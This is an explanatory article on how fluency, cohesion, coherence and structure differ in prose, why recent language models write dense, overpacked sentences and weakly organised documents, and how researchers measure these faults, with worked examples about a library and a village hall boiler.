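# Why language models write fluent but poorly structured prose, and how their writing is assessed

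## What fluency, coherence and structure mean in prose

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, essays, summaries and long reports. Their writing is usually grammatical. *In 2019 LM output was fluent but not trustworthy* (Reiter, 2024) notes that language models already wrote fluent text in 2019, some years before most people had heard of them. Readers and editors complain instead about sentences with too much packed into them, paragraphs that don't develop a point, and long documents whose parts could swap places without anyone noticing.

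"Bad writing" is too loose a phrase for sorting these complaints. Four narrower terms do most of the work.

| Term | Meaning | What a fault looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How grammatical and natural the wording is, sentence by sentence | "She have went to the shop." |
| Cohesion | The visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated words and connectives (*so*, *but*, *therefore*) | A letter opens with "He refused it again", and nothing tells the reader who refused what |
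| Coherence | Whether the ideas fit together so that a reader can follow the line of thought | News of a man's train journey, then the remark that he likes spinach |
| Structure | The choice, order and weight of points in a paragraph or document, given its purpose | A fire notice gives the history of the building before the way to the exit |

### Where the definitions come from

In Halliday and Hasan's classic 1976 account, cohesion occurs where a reader can interpret one element of a text only by referring to another. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to grade written explanations, quotes this account. For example, if a recipe tells the cook to core six apples and then put "them" in a dish, the cook has to refer back to the apples to interpret "them". The linguist Morgan objected in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension* (1978) that the cook can only work out what "them"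 means by first assuming that the recipe makes sense. If Morgan is right, cohesive links depend on coherence at least as much as they contribute to it. This matters for measurement because software can count pronouns and repeated words far more easily than it can follow a line of thought. Carrell's *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* was already criticising the use of cohesion to measure coherence in 1982.

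*Discourse Coherence* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) contrasts a man who takes a train from Paris to Istanbul and likes spinach with a woman who takes the same train and has a conference to attend. Only the conference gives a reason for the journey, and linguists call this kind of connection a coherence relation. Relations between neighbouring sentences make a text locally coherent. A text is globally coherent when the whole fits a larger pattern, such as the claim and supporting premises of a persuasive essay. A long document can have plenty of local coherence but very little global coherence.

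Some linguists, including Tanya Reinhart (1980), treat cohesion as part of coherence. Reinhart sets three conditions for coherence: the sentences must be formally connected, they must all be able to be true in the same world, and they must be relevant to the topic. *CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) used her account to analyse machine-written stories. Keeping cohesion and coherence separate is more useful for judging machine text, because each can occur without the other.

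Structure also involves the writer's purpose. Rhetorical Structure Theory, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the most common model of how the parts of a text fit together, captures part of this. It usually pairs a nucleus, a span of text that is central to the writer's purpose, with a satellite, a less central span that supports it. For example, "Kevin must be here" is a nucleus, and a statement that his car is outside is a satellite that gives evidence for it. A reader who cannot tell the nucleus from the satellite will miss the writer's point, even if the sentences are good.

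Studies of machine text often use these words loosely. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), a survey, counted more than 27 criteria and found that nearly half of those labelled "fluency" were really grammaticality or naturalness. The choice of definition can decide whether an overpacked sentence counts as a fault. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) told its raters to treat English as natural so long as it was grammatical, so a tangled but grammatical sentence would keep full marks. The same sentence would lose marks under the detailed definition of fluency in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which counts complex syntax as a fault. Definitions of coherence also vary, and the one in *FRABench and UFEval* (2025) includes a clear, organised progression, which covers much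 of structure. A score for fluency or coherence is therefore hard to interpret without the instructions used to assign it.

### How the four come apart

Take six sentences about an imaginary library, in an order that argues:

> The library should open on Sundays. Most people with full-time jobs can visit the library only at weekends. On Saturdays, readers fill every desk by eleven. Visitors filled the library on every Sunday of a trial last spring. Sunday opening would cost £9,000 a year. The council spends £12,000 a year on a library van that nobody uses.

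Now the same six, shuffled:

> Visitors filled the library on every Sunday of a trial last spring. The council spends £12,000 a year on a library van that nobody uses. The library should open on Sundays. Sunday opening would cost £9,000 a year. On Saturdays, readers fill every desk by eleven. Most people with full-time jobs can visit the library only at weekends.

In the arguing version, each sentence answers a question that the previous one raises: why Sundays, whether Saturdays would do, whether anybody would come, what it would cost, and where the money would come from. In the shuffled version, the van seems irrelevant because it appears before any mention of cost, and the proposal comes third and reads as one more fact about the library. The two versions are equally fluent and almost equally cohesive, since the same words recur in both and neither has connectives between its sentences.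 Shuffling weakens the structure, which makes the text much less coherent, though a patient reader could rebuild the argument.

Aristotle's test for this, in the *Poetics*, is whether moving or removing any one incident of a plot would dislocate the whole. The arguing version nearly passes, since the van has to follow the cost. The shuffled version fails because its sentences could go in any order. Toolan, in *Coherence*, a reference article on narrative, considers the standard too strict for long works, and most novels could indeed lose a few lines without harm. The test is still useful as a rough check on an argument.

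Stefanowitsch (2020), in *From clause to text*, ran the same experiment on Wikipedia's entry for the apple corer. In the shuffled entry, the core comes out of the tool before the tool has gone into an apple. He explained that English sentences tend to start with something the reader already knows and put new information later, so shuffling them breaks the links between them. Hu and colleagues used a similar effect to make short summaries less coherent while leaving each sentence sound, by swapping sentences around or putting in the wrong connectives.

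Cohesion without coherence is easy to produce:

> The river was high that morning. Therefore my aunt speaks Portuguese. However, she also owns the river, and so it closes at noon. As a result, noon is cheaper in winter. Nevertheless, it arrived.

The grammar is sound and every sentence has some tie to its neighbour, whether a connective, a pronoun or a repeated word. It makes no sense. The reverse case is far more common in good prose:

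> Snow fell all night. No buses ran. The school stayed shut. Thirty children built a wall across the high street.

There are no connectives or pronouns here, and the reader supplies each "so" without effort. Writers often leave out connectives. Jurafsky and Martin describe the Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of English text in which linguists labelled the relations between adjoining passages. About 18,000 of the relations have an explicit connective and about 16,000 have none.

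Connectives help a reader when the thought behind them is sound. But adding them to a badly organised text does not fix it, as the language-teaching writer Scott Thornbury pointed out. He reprints an invented story about a man who cannot decide whether to go to work in a snowstorm. Nearly every sentence uses a "therefore", a "then" or a "however", and the story is tiresome to read, though correct and easy to follow. He thinks students often write this way after too much drilling in linking words.

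Real machine text can also be fluent without being coherent. Maimon and Tsarfaty had several versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model family that predates today's assistants, write 500 short stories, and then corrected the grammar and punctuation by hand. Raters read the stories one sentence at a time and picked a reason whenever something didn't fit. Most stories scored well. In the others, the most common complaints were of a type the study labels "cohesion", such as a character nobody had introduced or a sentence with no sensible relation to the ones before. Stories that drew more of these complaints tended to get lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81), and the link was weaker for complaints of irrelevance (−0.44). Because the "cohesion" label covers sentences that make no sense as well as visible links such as pronouns, these figures can't show that raters cared more about pronouns than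 about meaning. But the raters did find real faults in text whose grammar had been corrected. The stories averaged six or seven sentences, too few to reveal much about structure.

### Purpose, reader and the literary exception

Whether an order is good depends on who is reading and why. Councillors who vote on Thursday on a library's trial of Sunday opening want a report that starts with the recommendation and the cost, then gives the main evidence, and leaves the week-by-week figures at the back for anyone who doubts it. A newspaper column for taxpayers who dislike new spending might well open with an example of waste and hold back the request for money until the reader is cross about it.

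A short story about the librarian could begin with her locking the door on the last Sunday and then go back to the start. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the film *Citizen Kane*, which begins with Kane's death. If the report followed the story's order, the councillors would have to wait for the one thing they need, while a story in the report's order would give away its ending. Both versions could still be coherent, which is the reason to treat structure as a separate property.

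The form of a text depends on custom as well as purpose. Stefanowitsch compared an encyclopedia entry, a recipe and a scene from a novel, all of which mention apple corers. The entry starts with a definition, the recipe with a list of ingredients, and the scene with a grandmother talking. Imperatives suit instructions, and English cookbooks use them, but a German cookbook from 1896 describes what the cook does. A writer has to know what the reader expects from that kind of text. Thornbury advises students to guess the intended reader's questions and then answer them, which is close to a working definition of structure.

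Unconventional literary writing is hard to fit to any of these definitions. *Tristram Shandy* leaves its topic for whole chapters. In *The Sound and the Fury*, Faulkner gives the name Quentin to both an uncle and his niece, though a repeated name ordinarily means the same person. The title of E. E. Cummings's poem "anyone lived in a pretty how town" would fail a simple test of fluency, yet Toolan reports that skilled readers find the story of a young couple in the poem. He concludes that coherence is ultimately in the reader's mind, and that a larger design, once a reader sees it, matters more than local breaks.

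This is hard to deny, but a definition of coherence loose enough to include Cummings will also include some nonsense. Toolan cites the linguists Brown and Yule, who held that people go on assuming a text makes sense until the evidence against it is overwhelming. Such a definition may therefore lead readers to overrate smooth machine text on a first reading. This is less of a problem for reports and arguments, because their purpose is usually plain enough to show whether a break in the order helps the reader. Close readers of experimental fiction will go on disagreeing about whether such breaks help.

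### How a model comes to write

A language model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "The library should open on", the word "Sundays" might get a high probability, "time" a lower one and "spinach" almost none. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It writes everything this way, from a greeting to a fifty-page report.

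The probabilities come from training. Developers run the program over an enormous body of mostly human writing, have it predict each next word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the word that followed more likely. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

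All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks. It commonly starts with sample answers for the model to imitate. In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to text that people would probably prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

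In training on checkable answers, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts mathematics or programming problems and a program, rather than a person, checks whether the results are right. Training then reinforces whatever led to correct results. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) observe in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that this kind of reward favours correct answers but not necessarily clear ones.

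### How the complaint has changed

The common complaint about machine prose has changed as developers added stages of post-training. Between about 2019 and 2021, people mostly saw text from models with little or no post-training, and it had crude faults that are now uncommon. A model would repeat the same phrase over and over, or drift off topic, so that a story about a lost dog ended in a tax office.

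The chat assistants that reached the public from 2022 wrote smoothly and kept to the point, but people began to complain that their writing was formulaic. Studies that Clark and colleagues cite found that models overused particular words, most famously "delve", and favoured a dense, noun-heavy style.

By 2026, a main complaint about machine text was its density. Clark and colleagues start from a widespread sense that such text has recently become harder to understand, and they found some of the features behind this in that year's models. They open with a parody, a sentence that is "quietly eating its own reader-patience budget". The phrase is grammatical and uses common words, but a reader still has to stop and work out what the budget is and how a sentence could eat it.

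## Convoluted and overpacked sentences

The parody about the reader-patience budget works because people recognise the style. Users of coding agents, models that edit and run software for them, have nicknamed it "Claudish" after Anthropic's Claude models. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* introduces a translator that Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist there, built to help people understand such text. The translator has had more than a million views on X.

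A sentence can be grammatical and still be overpacked or convoluted, and it is often both. It is overpacked when the writer has cut or compressed so much that the reader has to fill in the missing words to understand it. It is convoluted when related words are far apart, or come in an order that makes the reader wait or guess.

### What slows a reader down

Take the library that wants to open on Sundays, and suppose somebody wrote this about the cost:

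> The Sunday opening cost estimate the council footnoted last spring forgets the van.

The sentence is only thirteen words long, yet most people will need a second go at it. A plain version takes twice as many words:

> Last spring the council estimated the cost of Sunday opening. The figure appeared only in a footnote. It did not include any saving on the van.

Psycholinguists have found in experiments that certain constructions slow reading. Clark and colleagues used this research to choose which features to look for in machine text. The thirteen-word sentence contains six of these features.

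One is a long dependency. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and its length is the number of words from one to the other. The subject of "forgets" is "estimate", and the words that follow "estimate" are "the", "council", "footnoted", "last", "spring" and "forgets", so this dependency has a length of six. The reader has to keep the estimate in mind while working out a clause about the council, which strains working memory. People tend to avoid such long links when they speak or write. When a user was thinking of learning the guitar, Claude Sonnet 5 replied that an unused guitar teaches no chords, but it put eight words between "guitar" and "teaches".

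The twelve dependencies in the library sentence average 2.0 words in length. In the plain version, the average is about 1.5 and the longest is three. These averages are only a rough guide to difficulty. If an editor joined the last two plain sentences with "and", grammar software would record a nine-word link between "appeared" and "include", but readers would have no trouble with it.

The words "the council footnoted" form an object relative clause. They describe the estimate, which is also the object of "footnoted". English normally puts the object after the verb, but here it comes first. Adding "that" would at least show the reader where the clause starts. Without it, "estimate the council" can look for a moment like an instruction to guess the council's size. Familiar clauses of this type, such as "the job you hate", cause much less trouble.

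"Sunday opening cost estimate" is a stack of four nouns, and the grammar doesn't show which nouns belong together. It could mean an estimate of what it costs to open on Sundays, or an estimate made on a Sunday of what it costs to open. Clark and colleagues cite the newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", which could mean that the squad helped someone bitten by a dog or that it helped a dog bite someone. Clark and colleagues counted runs of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator", which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in a reply to a user.

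"Footnoted" is a noun used as a verb. Many such verbs are familiar and easy to understand, as in "bottle the whiskey", but an unusual one makes the reader reclassify the word and then guess the action. Here, the council may have put the estimate in a footnote or added a footnote to it. In one of the study's chats, Claude Fable 5 wrote "calendar it", presumably meaning that the user should put something on the calendar.

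An estimate that "forgets the van" also pairs a lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a person or an animal. Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to predict what a noun is doing in a sentence, so a mismatch can send them back to check. Researchers have recorded a brain response to such mismatches that they associate with reanalysis. The reader must then work out what the metaphor means, and here the estimate might leave out either the cost of the van or the saving from scrapping it. GPT-5.6 Terra used the same kind of metaphor in another of the study's chats: "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item."

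The sixth feature is the rare word pair. People read predictable words faster than surprising ones, and few readers will have seen "council footnoted" or "spring forgets" before. Clark and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent words that never appear in a large sample of human text. They also calculated perplexity, which here measures how surprising each word is, given the two words before it. Some rare pairs are unavoidable because new ideas and unusual subjects produce them.

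Most of these features save words. Clark and colleagues suspect that training that favours short outputs encourages these features. They tested this separately by training a small model with a length penalty.

### How often recent models write this way

In their first experiment, Clark and colleagues measured the six features in text collected from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic; GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol from OpenAI; and two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5 from Z.ai and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The other five were small open models at different stages of training. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and an "instruct" model post-trained to follow instructions. Three were versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B, a base model, an instruct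 model and "Think", which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The models wrote in three settings:

- **Chat.** Twelve models each held ten conversations, 120 in all, on topics such as renting a home or finding a briefcase of cash. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human user. Most conversations ran to twelve replies.
- **Coding.** The nine larger models each worked on five real software projects, which gave 45 sessions. They looked for bugs, fixed them and answered questions from a simulated owner. The count covers only what a model wrote to the owner at the end of each turn, and leaves out the code.
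- **Essays.** All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total. Base models cannot hold a conversation, so they appear only here.

The researchers compared the models' chat responses with film and television subtitles, their coding responses with posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and their essays with 2,934 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, all graded 5 or 6 out of 6. The essays make the fairest comparison because the models and pupils answered the same assignments, although a competent adult might also choose rarer wording than a fourteen-year-old. Subtitles are a poorer match because film characters seldom set out arguments.

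A model's wording might also be odd because its content is odd. To control for content, the researchers machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English. This should change the phrasing but keep most of the meaning. For example, "calendar it" might become "put it on the calendar". If a feature is less common after translation, the model could have said the same thing in a more ordinary way.

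Longer sentences have longer dependencies, so the researchers also corrected for sentence length. They sorted sentences into five length bands and weighted the bands to match Wikipedia, so that a model couldn't score high just by writing long sentences. They dropped every sentence of more than 30 words, perhaps including the most tangled ones.

The table gives the results for the nine larger models.

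| Feature | Against human text | Against the translated version, in chat and coding | Against the translated version, in essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all nine models (essays only) | More in almost all models | More, by a smaller margin |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | More in all nine models (essays only) | More in most models | More in most models |
| Nouns used as verbs | No general excess (essays only) | More in most models | More, by a smaller margin |
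| Object relatives without "that" | More in most models, in chat | More in most models | More in most models |
| Stacked nouns | More in most models, in chat | More in most models | A clear change in only two models |
| Long dependencies | Longer in most models, in chat | Longer in most models | The same or slightly shorter |

The researchers had no human figures for the first three features in chat or coding. They used the subtitles and Stack Exchange posts to decide which word pairs were rare, and did not score those texts for the two verb features. The claim that all nine models exceed people on rare word pairs and inanimate subjects is therefore based only on school essays.

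Object relatives with "that" were less common in the models' own text than after translation. The models evidently used relative clauses often and tended to omit the optional "that".

The translation test may be weak evidence, because translation software favours common wording and would probably reduce the number of rare word pairs in a good novelist's prose too. A fall in rare word pairs shows that a more ordinary phrase existed, but not that a human writer would have chosen it. However, the same software made little difference to text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model. If translation alone explained the effect, rare word pairs should have fallen in those texts as well.

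The effects were weaker in essays, and the effect on long dependencies disappeared. Clark and colleagues tentatively suggest that long exchanges may encourage compression, since chat and coding involve many turns while an essay answers a single request. School essays are also very conventional, and a model that has seen thousands of them may keep to the usual pattern. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the settings differ in subject as well as length.

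The effects varied widely between models. Within the Olmo family, they grew from the base model to the instruct model to the reasoning model, Olmo Think, where they were as large as in the frontier models. Olmo Think has only seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so a model does not have to be big to write like this. Post-training also does not always produce the style, since the instruct version of Llama 3.1 showed little of it.

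Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, so newer models are not necessarily denser. In eight of the comparisons, the 95% intervals, which show the uncertainty around each figure, did not overlap. The other gaps could be partly due to chance, because each model had only ten chats and five coding sessions. The tests against the translated text also do not correct for the large number of comparisons, so a single significant result for one model means little, but the pattern across nine models is much harder to attribute to chance.

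### The noun-heavy style of earlier models

Complaints about dense prose are older than these models. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, which ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They asked each model to continue the first passage for 500 more words in the same style and tone, then compared the result with the human's second passage on 66 grammatical and stylistic features.

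The post-trained versions used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" from "develop", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. One sentence from Llama 3 70B Instruct had four and included the phrase "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution, while also promoting sustainable consumption patterns". Nominalizations let a writer leave out who did what. "Habitat destruction", for example, leaves out who is destroying the habitat, which the reader may not know.

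The same models used present participial clauses, the "-ing" phrases attached to a main clause, at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o used them most, at 5.3 times the human rate. For example, it wrote: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The sentence is easy enough to follow, but it packs in three actions and makes two of them subordinate, whether or not they matter less. GPT-4o also used about half as many passives without a named agent ("mistakes were made") as the human writers did, so the common advice to avoid the passive would have done little to improve its prose.

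The Llama base models stayed close to human rates on most features, and the larger models were no closer than the smaller ones. The post-trained models, by contrast, wrote this way even when given 500 words in the right style. A program that Reinhart and colleagues trained on the 66 features misclassified only 4.2% of the machine passages as human.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) later found a similar pattern in other models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It compared them with people in several kinds of writing, including conversation, instructions and academic prose. All the models tended to overuse participial clauses and nominalizations in every kind of writing, except that the Qwen models did not in creative writing.

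*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays by models had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns as essays by people. Models told to make minimal edits to someone else's essay still cut the pronouns by 31 to 56%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. Many of the lost pronouns were probably "I" and "my", since the edited essays moved from personal experience towards an impersonal, academic style.

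Reinhart and colleagues found dense prose, as did Clark and colleagues, and in both studies the base models were closer to human writing than most of the post-trained models. But the two teams counted different features, and neither ran its tests on the other's models, so the evidence is not quite enough to show that models went from abstract nouns in 2024 to rare pairings and noun-verbs in 2026.

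### Whether real readers struggle

Clark and colleagues did not test how people read the text. They inferred that it was difficult from earlier research, much of it on eye movements and reading times, in which people read sentences with these constructions more slowly. The inference is reasonable but imperfect, because laboratory sentences usually contain a single, severe difficulty, while the counts include many easy cases. For example, "the job you hate", from a Kimi K2.5 chat, counts as an object relative without "that", and "mirrors" and "pooling" count as nouns used as verbs. A text with twice as many of these features is therefore not necessarily twice as hard. But several features in one sentence may do more harm than the same number spread over a page, and counting each feature separately does not show this.

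The most direct evidence from readers points the other way, though the model is old. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 polish passages from 2022 research papers. The polished passages had longer and more difficult words and more adverbial clauses, which specify when, why or how something happens. Twenty researchers in language technology compared the two versions of each passage. They tended to find the polished one clearer, by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, a moderate effect. In later interviews, five of them expressed generally negative views of machine writing.

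This was a pilot study with only two raters for each pair of passages, and many raters sometimes preferred the original. Some of the instructions to GPT-3.5 asked for better readability or coherence. The study recorded raters' impressions, such as whether they had read a passage smoothly, but did not test their comprehension. GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, also had different faults from a 2026 coding agent. Even so, Miletić and Falk give a good reason not to assume that every departure from human grammar makes a text harder to read.

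Researchers can also look for signs of difficulty in ordinary use. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that Americans had with ChatGPT or Google's Gemini between July and October 2025. The users had agreed to share the conversations and received payment. The researchers looked for users who repeated or rephrased an earlier request and users who said that an answer had confused them.

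To find the repeated requests, a program reduced each prompt to its content words and compared it with every earlier prompt in the conversation, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.72 or more counted as a repeat. If all the content words of the shorter prompt appeared in the longer one, the pair scored at least 0.85. If someone asks "What does travel insurance cost?" and then "What does travel insurance cost for a 70-year-old skier?", the second prompt counts as a repeat because it contains "travel", "insurance" and "cost". But the user may have understood the first answer and moved on to the next question.

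Repeated prompts can show where real conversations stalled, on a scale no laboratory could match, but they cannot show why. A user may ask again because the answer was wrong, incomplete or about something else, however well written it was. The method also misses readers who understand a paragraph only after rereading it several times, who give up, or who misunderstand it without noticing. A statement such as "I don't get your answer" is better evidence of a problem with the answer itself, but many confused users will not make one.

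Wang and colleagues found no consistent effect of length or readability. Longer answers were associated with slightly fewer repeated prompts. The odds of a repeat fell by about 0.3% for each extra word, or by about a quarter for an extra hundred words if that rate held. Readability had no clear link with repeats, but answers that scored as easier to read drew slightly more statements of confusion, the opposite of what one would expect.

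The study measured readability with Flesch Reading Ease, which depends only on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score. The study did not measure long dependencies or stacked nouns, so it gives no reason to doubt that they slow people down. Its closest measure was information density, the ratio of content words to grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but this measure had no clear effect by itself.

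Some combinations of features did matter. In conversations about money, longer answers drew fewer statements of confusion when their density was low and more when it was high. The extra words presumably helped when they explained something and hurt when they added more to take in. This result did not recur in conversations about health, so it is tentative. The evidence on vocabulary is firmer. In both subjects, a more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeated prompts when answers were short, but the advantage shrank as answers grew longer. The researchers suggest that readers can cope with one kind of complexity as long as the others stay low, although they did not measure mental effort directly.

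These findings are all correlations. The odds of a repeated prompt were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT, even after the researchers controlled for the subject, the user's aim and every answer feature they measured. The people who chose Gemini may have differed from those who chose ChatGPT, or the answers may have differed in ways the study did not measure, such as the order of an explanation.

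The user's goal also made a large difference. In conversations about money, the odds that users said they were confused were about two and a half times as high when they wanted to learn about a subject, and a quarter lower when they wanted a simple fact. This may be mostly because unfamiliar material is hard to understand however it is written. But someone trying to learn what a bond is also has to get through tangled sentences that someone who only wants an exchange rate can skip.

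## Weak paragraphs and weak long documents

An editor could untangle every sentence in a report and still have a bad report. Faults of this kind are harder to point to than a stack of nouns, because each sentence may be fine by itself. Suppose the committee of a village hall asks for a paragraph on whether to replace the boiler, and gets this invented one:

> The village hall plays a vital role in community life. Its boiler is 31 years old and broke down four times last winter. The hall also has a piano, which a volunteer tuned in March. A new boiler would cost £14,000. Heating is an important consideration for any public building. The playgroup cancelled nine sessions because of the cold. The boiler, the piano and the playgroup all show how much the hall matters to the village.

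The grammar is sound and no sentence needs a second reading, but the paragraph never says whether to replace the boiler.

### One paragraph, sentence by sentence

The opening remark about community life would be true of any village hall, and the committee already believes it. It leads the reader to expect a paragraph on what the hall does for people, so the boiler's age comes as a surprise. The four breakdowns are strong evidence, but the paragraph never states the claim they support. The piano has nothing to do with heating, yet it gets almost as many words as the breakdowns. The paragraph then gives the price before it has given the reader a reason to spend the money.

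The sentence about heating in public buildings could be cut without loss. The main harm, the cancelled playgroup sessions, appears near the end, with no mention that the boiler caused the cold. The last sentence returns to the opening remark and presents the piano as support for it.

To repair the paragraph, the writer has to decide what the committee most needs to know:

> The hall needs a new boiler before next winter. The present one is 31 years old, and last winter it broke down four times. The playgroup cancelled nine sessions because the hall was too cold for small children. A new boiler would cost £14,000. The committee spent £2,600 on repairs last winter, so at that rate the new boiler would pay for itself in five or six years.

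This version has a controlling point, a claim that the other sentences explain or support. It leaves out the piano and ends with a calculation, whereas the original ended by repeating its opening. It also adds the repair bill, because the original gave a price but nothing to compare it with, and reordering the sentences would not have supplied that information.

The faults in the first version can occur separately. A paragraph may have a clear point and still end with a line that restates it, or it may follow a sensible order but give a minor point as much room as a major one. If its sentences could be reordered without loss, that is a bad sign in an argument, though not in an inventory of the hall's furniture.

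Long documents have two further faults, repetition and contradiction. A forty-page report on the hall might explain the same breakdowns in three chapters, or give the boiler's age as 31 years on one page and 25 on another.

### Bullets and headings

A writer could also set out the repaired paragraph as a list:

- Hall needs new boiler before next winter
- Present boiler: 31 years old, four breakdowns
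- Playgroup: nine cancelled sessions
- New boiler: £14,000
- Repairs last winter: £2,600

The list is easier to scan, but it leaves out the words "but" and "so". A reader can't tell whether the £2,600 is a reason to buy the boiler or a further expense. Bullets and headings are visible formatting, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a document to be well structured.

In *For the love of God, learn to paragraph*, an essay on machine prose, Robbins calls bullet points "pebbles, not bricks" because they lie in a heap and hold nothing up. The essay describes three ways to divide a text badly. Too few breaks make the reader keep a long block in mind and guess where one thought ends. Breaks in the wrong places make the reader expect a new thought that never comes. If there are too many headings and bold phrases, the reader can't tell which ones matter.

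A commenter in *I don’t want to read LLM output*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, also objected that bullet points do not make writing structured, and complained that AI prose is both dense and meandering. These are the opinions of irritated readers, and neither offers measurements. Robbins also does not measure the suggested cause, that people who rated answers in a hurry mistook formatting for coherence.

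Headings help a reader find the right page of a long report, and bullets suit parallel items, such as the ingredients of a recipe or the bids from four heating engineers. A fair test of a report's structure is whether the reader can still tell the conclusion from the evidence once the formatting is removed. A well-structured report passes, though it becomes less convenient to use. If a report fails, the writer used headings in place of an argument.

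### How researchers measure structure

No program can count good paragraphs directly, so researchers measure things that tend to go with them. There are four common approaches.

One way to measure coherence is to track people and things from sentence to sentence. Jurafsky and Martin describe the entity grid, a table with a row for every sentence and a column for every person or thing in the text. Each cell records whether that person or thing is the sentence's subject, its object, present in some other role, or absent. Software then counts the patterns of roles down each column, on the theory that a coherent text keeps a few people or things in prominent roles for several sentences.

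In the first boiler paragraph, the piano appears once as an object, is absent for three sentences and returns in the last line. A grid can detect this pattern. But because it records only mentions, it would give a high score to seven empty remarks about the boiler and a low score to the earlier passage about snow, buses and a closed school, in which no noun recurs.

Another approach represents a text as a tree, using the relations of Rhetorical Structure Theory. A trained reader or a program divides the text into clauses, joins neighbouring clauses by one of the relations, and keeps joining the resulting groups until one tree covers the whole text. In the repaired paragraph, the breakdowns and the cancelled sessions would be attached to the opening claim as evidence. *QUDsim* (Namuduri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which the higher levels of such trees helped to distinguish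 machine text from human text. However, the label "evidence" doesn't show whether the evidence is any good, careful readers may draw different trees for the same passage, and a program will draw a tree even for a paragraph that has no point.

A third approach treats a text as a series of answers to implicit questions, which linguists call questions under discussion. The repaired paragraph answers "What should the committee do?", then "What is wrong with the old boiler?", "Who suffered?" and "Is it worth the money?" The first version digresses to answer "What else does the hall own?" This approach comes close to how an editor reads, but people find it hard to apply consistently. When Namuduri and colleagues asked pairs of linguistics students to mark the sentences that answered a given question, the two selections overlapped by only 45% on average. The method also doesn't show whether a question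 was worth answering.

The easiest approach is to shuffle the sentences. A program is given the original text and a shuffled copy, and has to pick the original. The texts don't need labels, so researchers can run the test on thousands of them. But a program can often succeed by detecting that "it" comes before the noun it refers to, or that a "however" has nothing to contrast with. The test also assumes that the author's order was good, and it can't detect irrelevant material.

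None of these approaches handles weight well, because how much space a point deserves depends on the purpose of the text. Researchers who study weight therefore tend to pick one kind of writing and label its important parts, such as the climax of a film.

### The shape of machine stories

Namuduri and colleagues used implicit questions to compare the organisation of different texts. GPT-4o divided each text into segments on a single topic, removed names and details, and wrote one or two general questions for each segment. It then searched a second text for sentences that answered them. If three of the four sentences that answered a question were in the same segment, that segment scored 0.75 for the question. The program averaged these scores over all the questions from a segment, then repeated the procedure with the texts swapped. It combined the two results with a harmonic mean, which stays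 low if either one is low. Pairs of segments that scored above a threshold counted as matching.

The collection held 90 texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and ten by people. It covered obituaries, short stories and blog posts. One prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA has to tell the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. In a variant, the secret was that the Earth is at the centre of the solar system. In Gemini's stories for both prompts and GPT-4o's for the first, a leader receives a briefing, hears how and why officials kept the secret, and reflects on the burden of keeping it. A person who answered the first prompt wrote a series of memories.

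Namuduri and colleagues also counted templates, which are places where two consecutive segments of one text match two consecutive segments of another. On average, a text by Claude and one by GPT-4o shared 1.2 templates, while a text by Gemini and one by a person shared 0.3. Claude's texts, however, shared slightly more templates with the human texts (0.9) than with Gemini's (0.8).

Ten human texts are too few to settle much, and they averaged 1,216 words, against 455 for the models' texts. The measure agreed only modestly with human judgements of which segments matched, scoring 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches. GPT-4o mini scored 0.36 when asked directly how similar two segments were. Readers also expect a shared template in some texts, such as obituaries, so using one is not always a fault.

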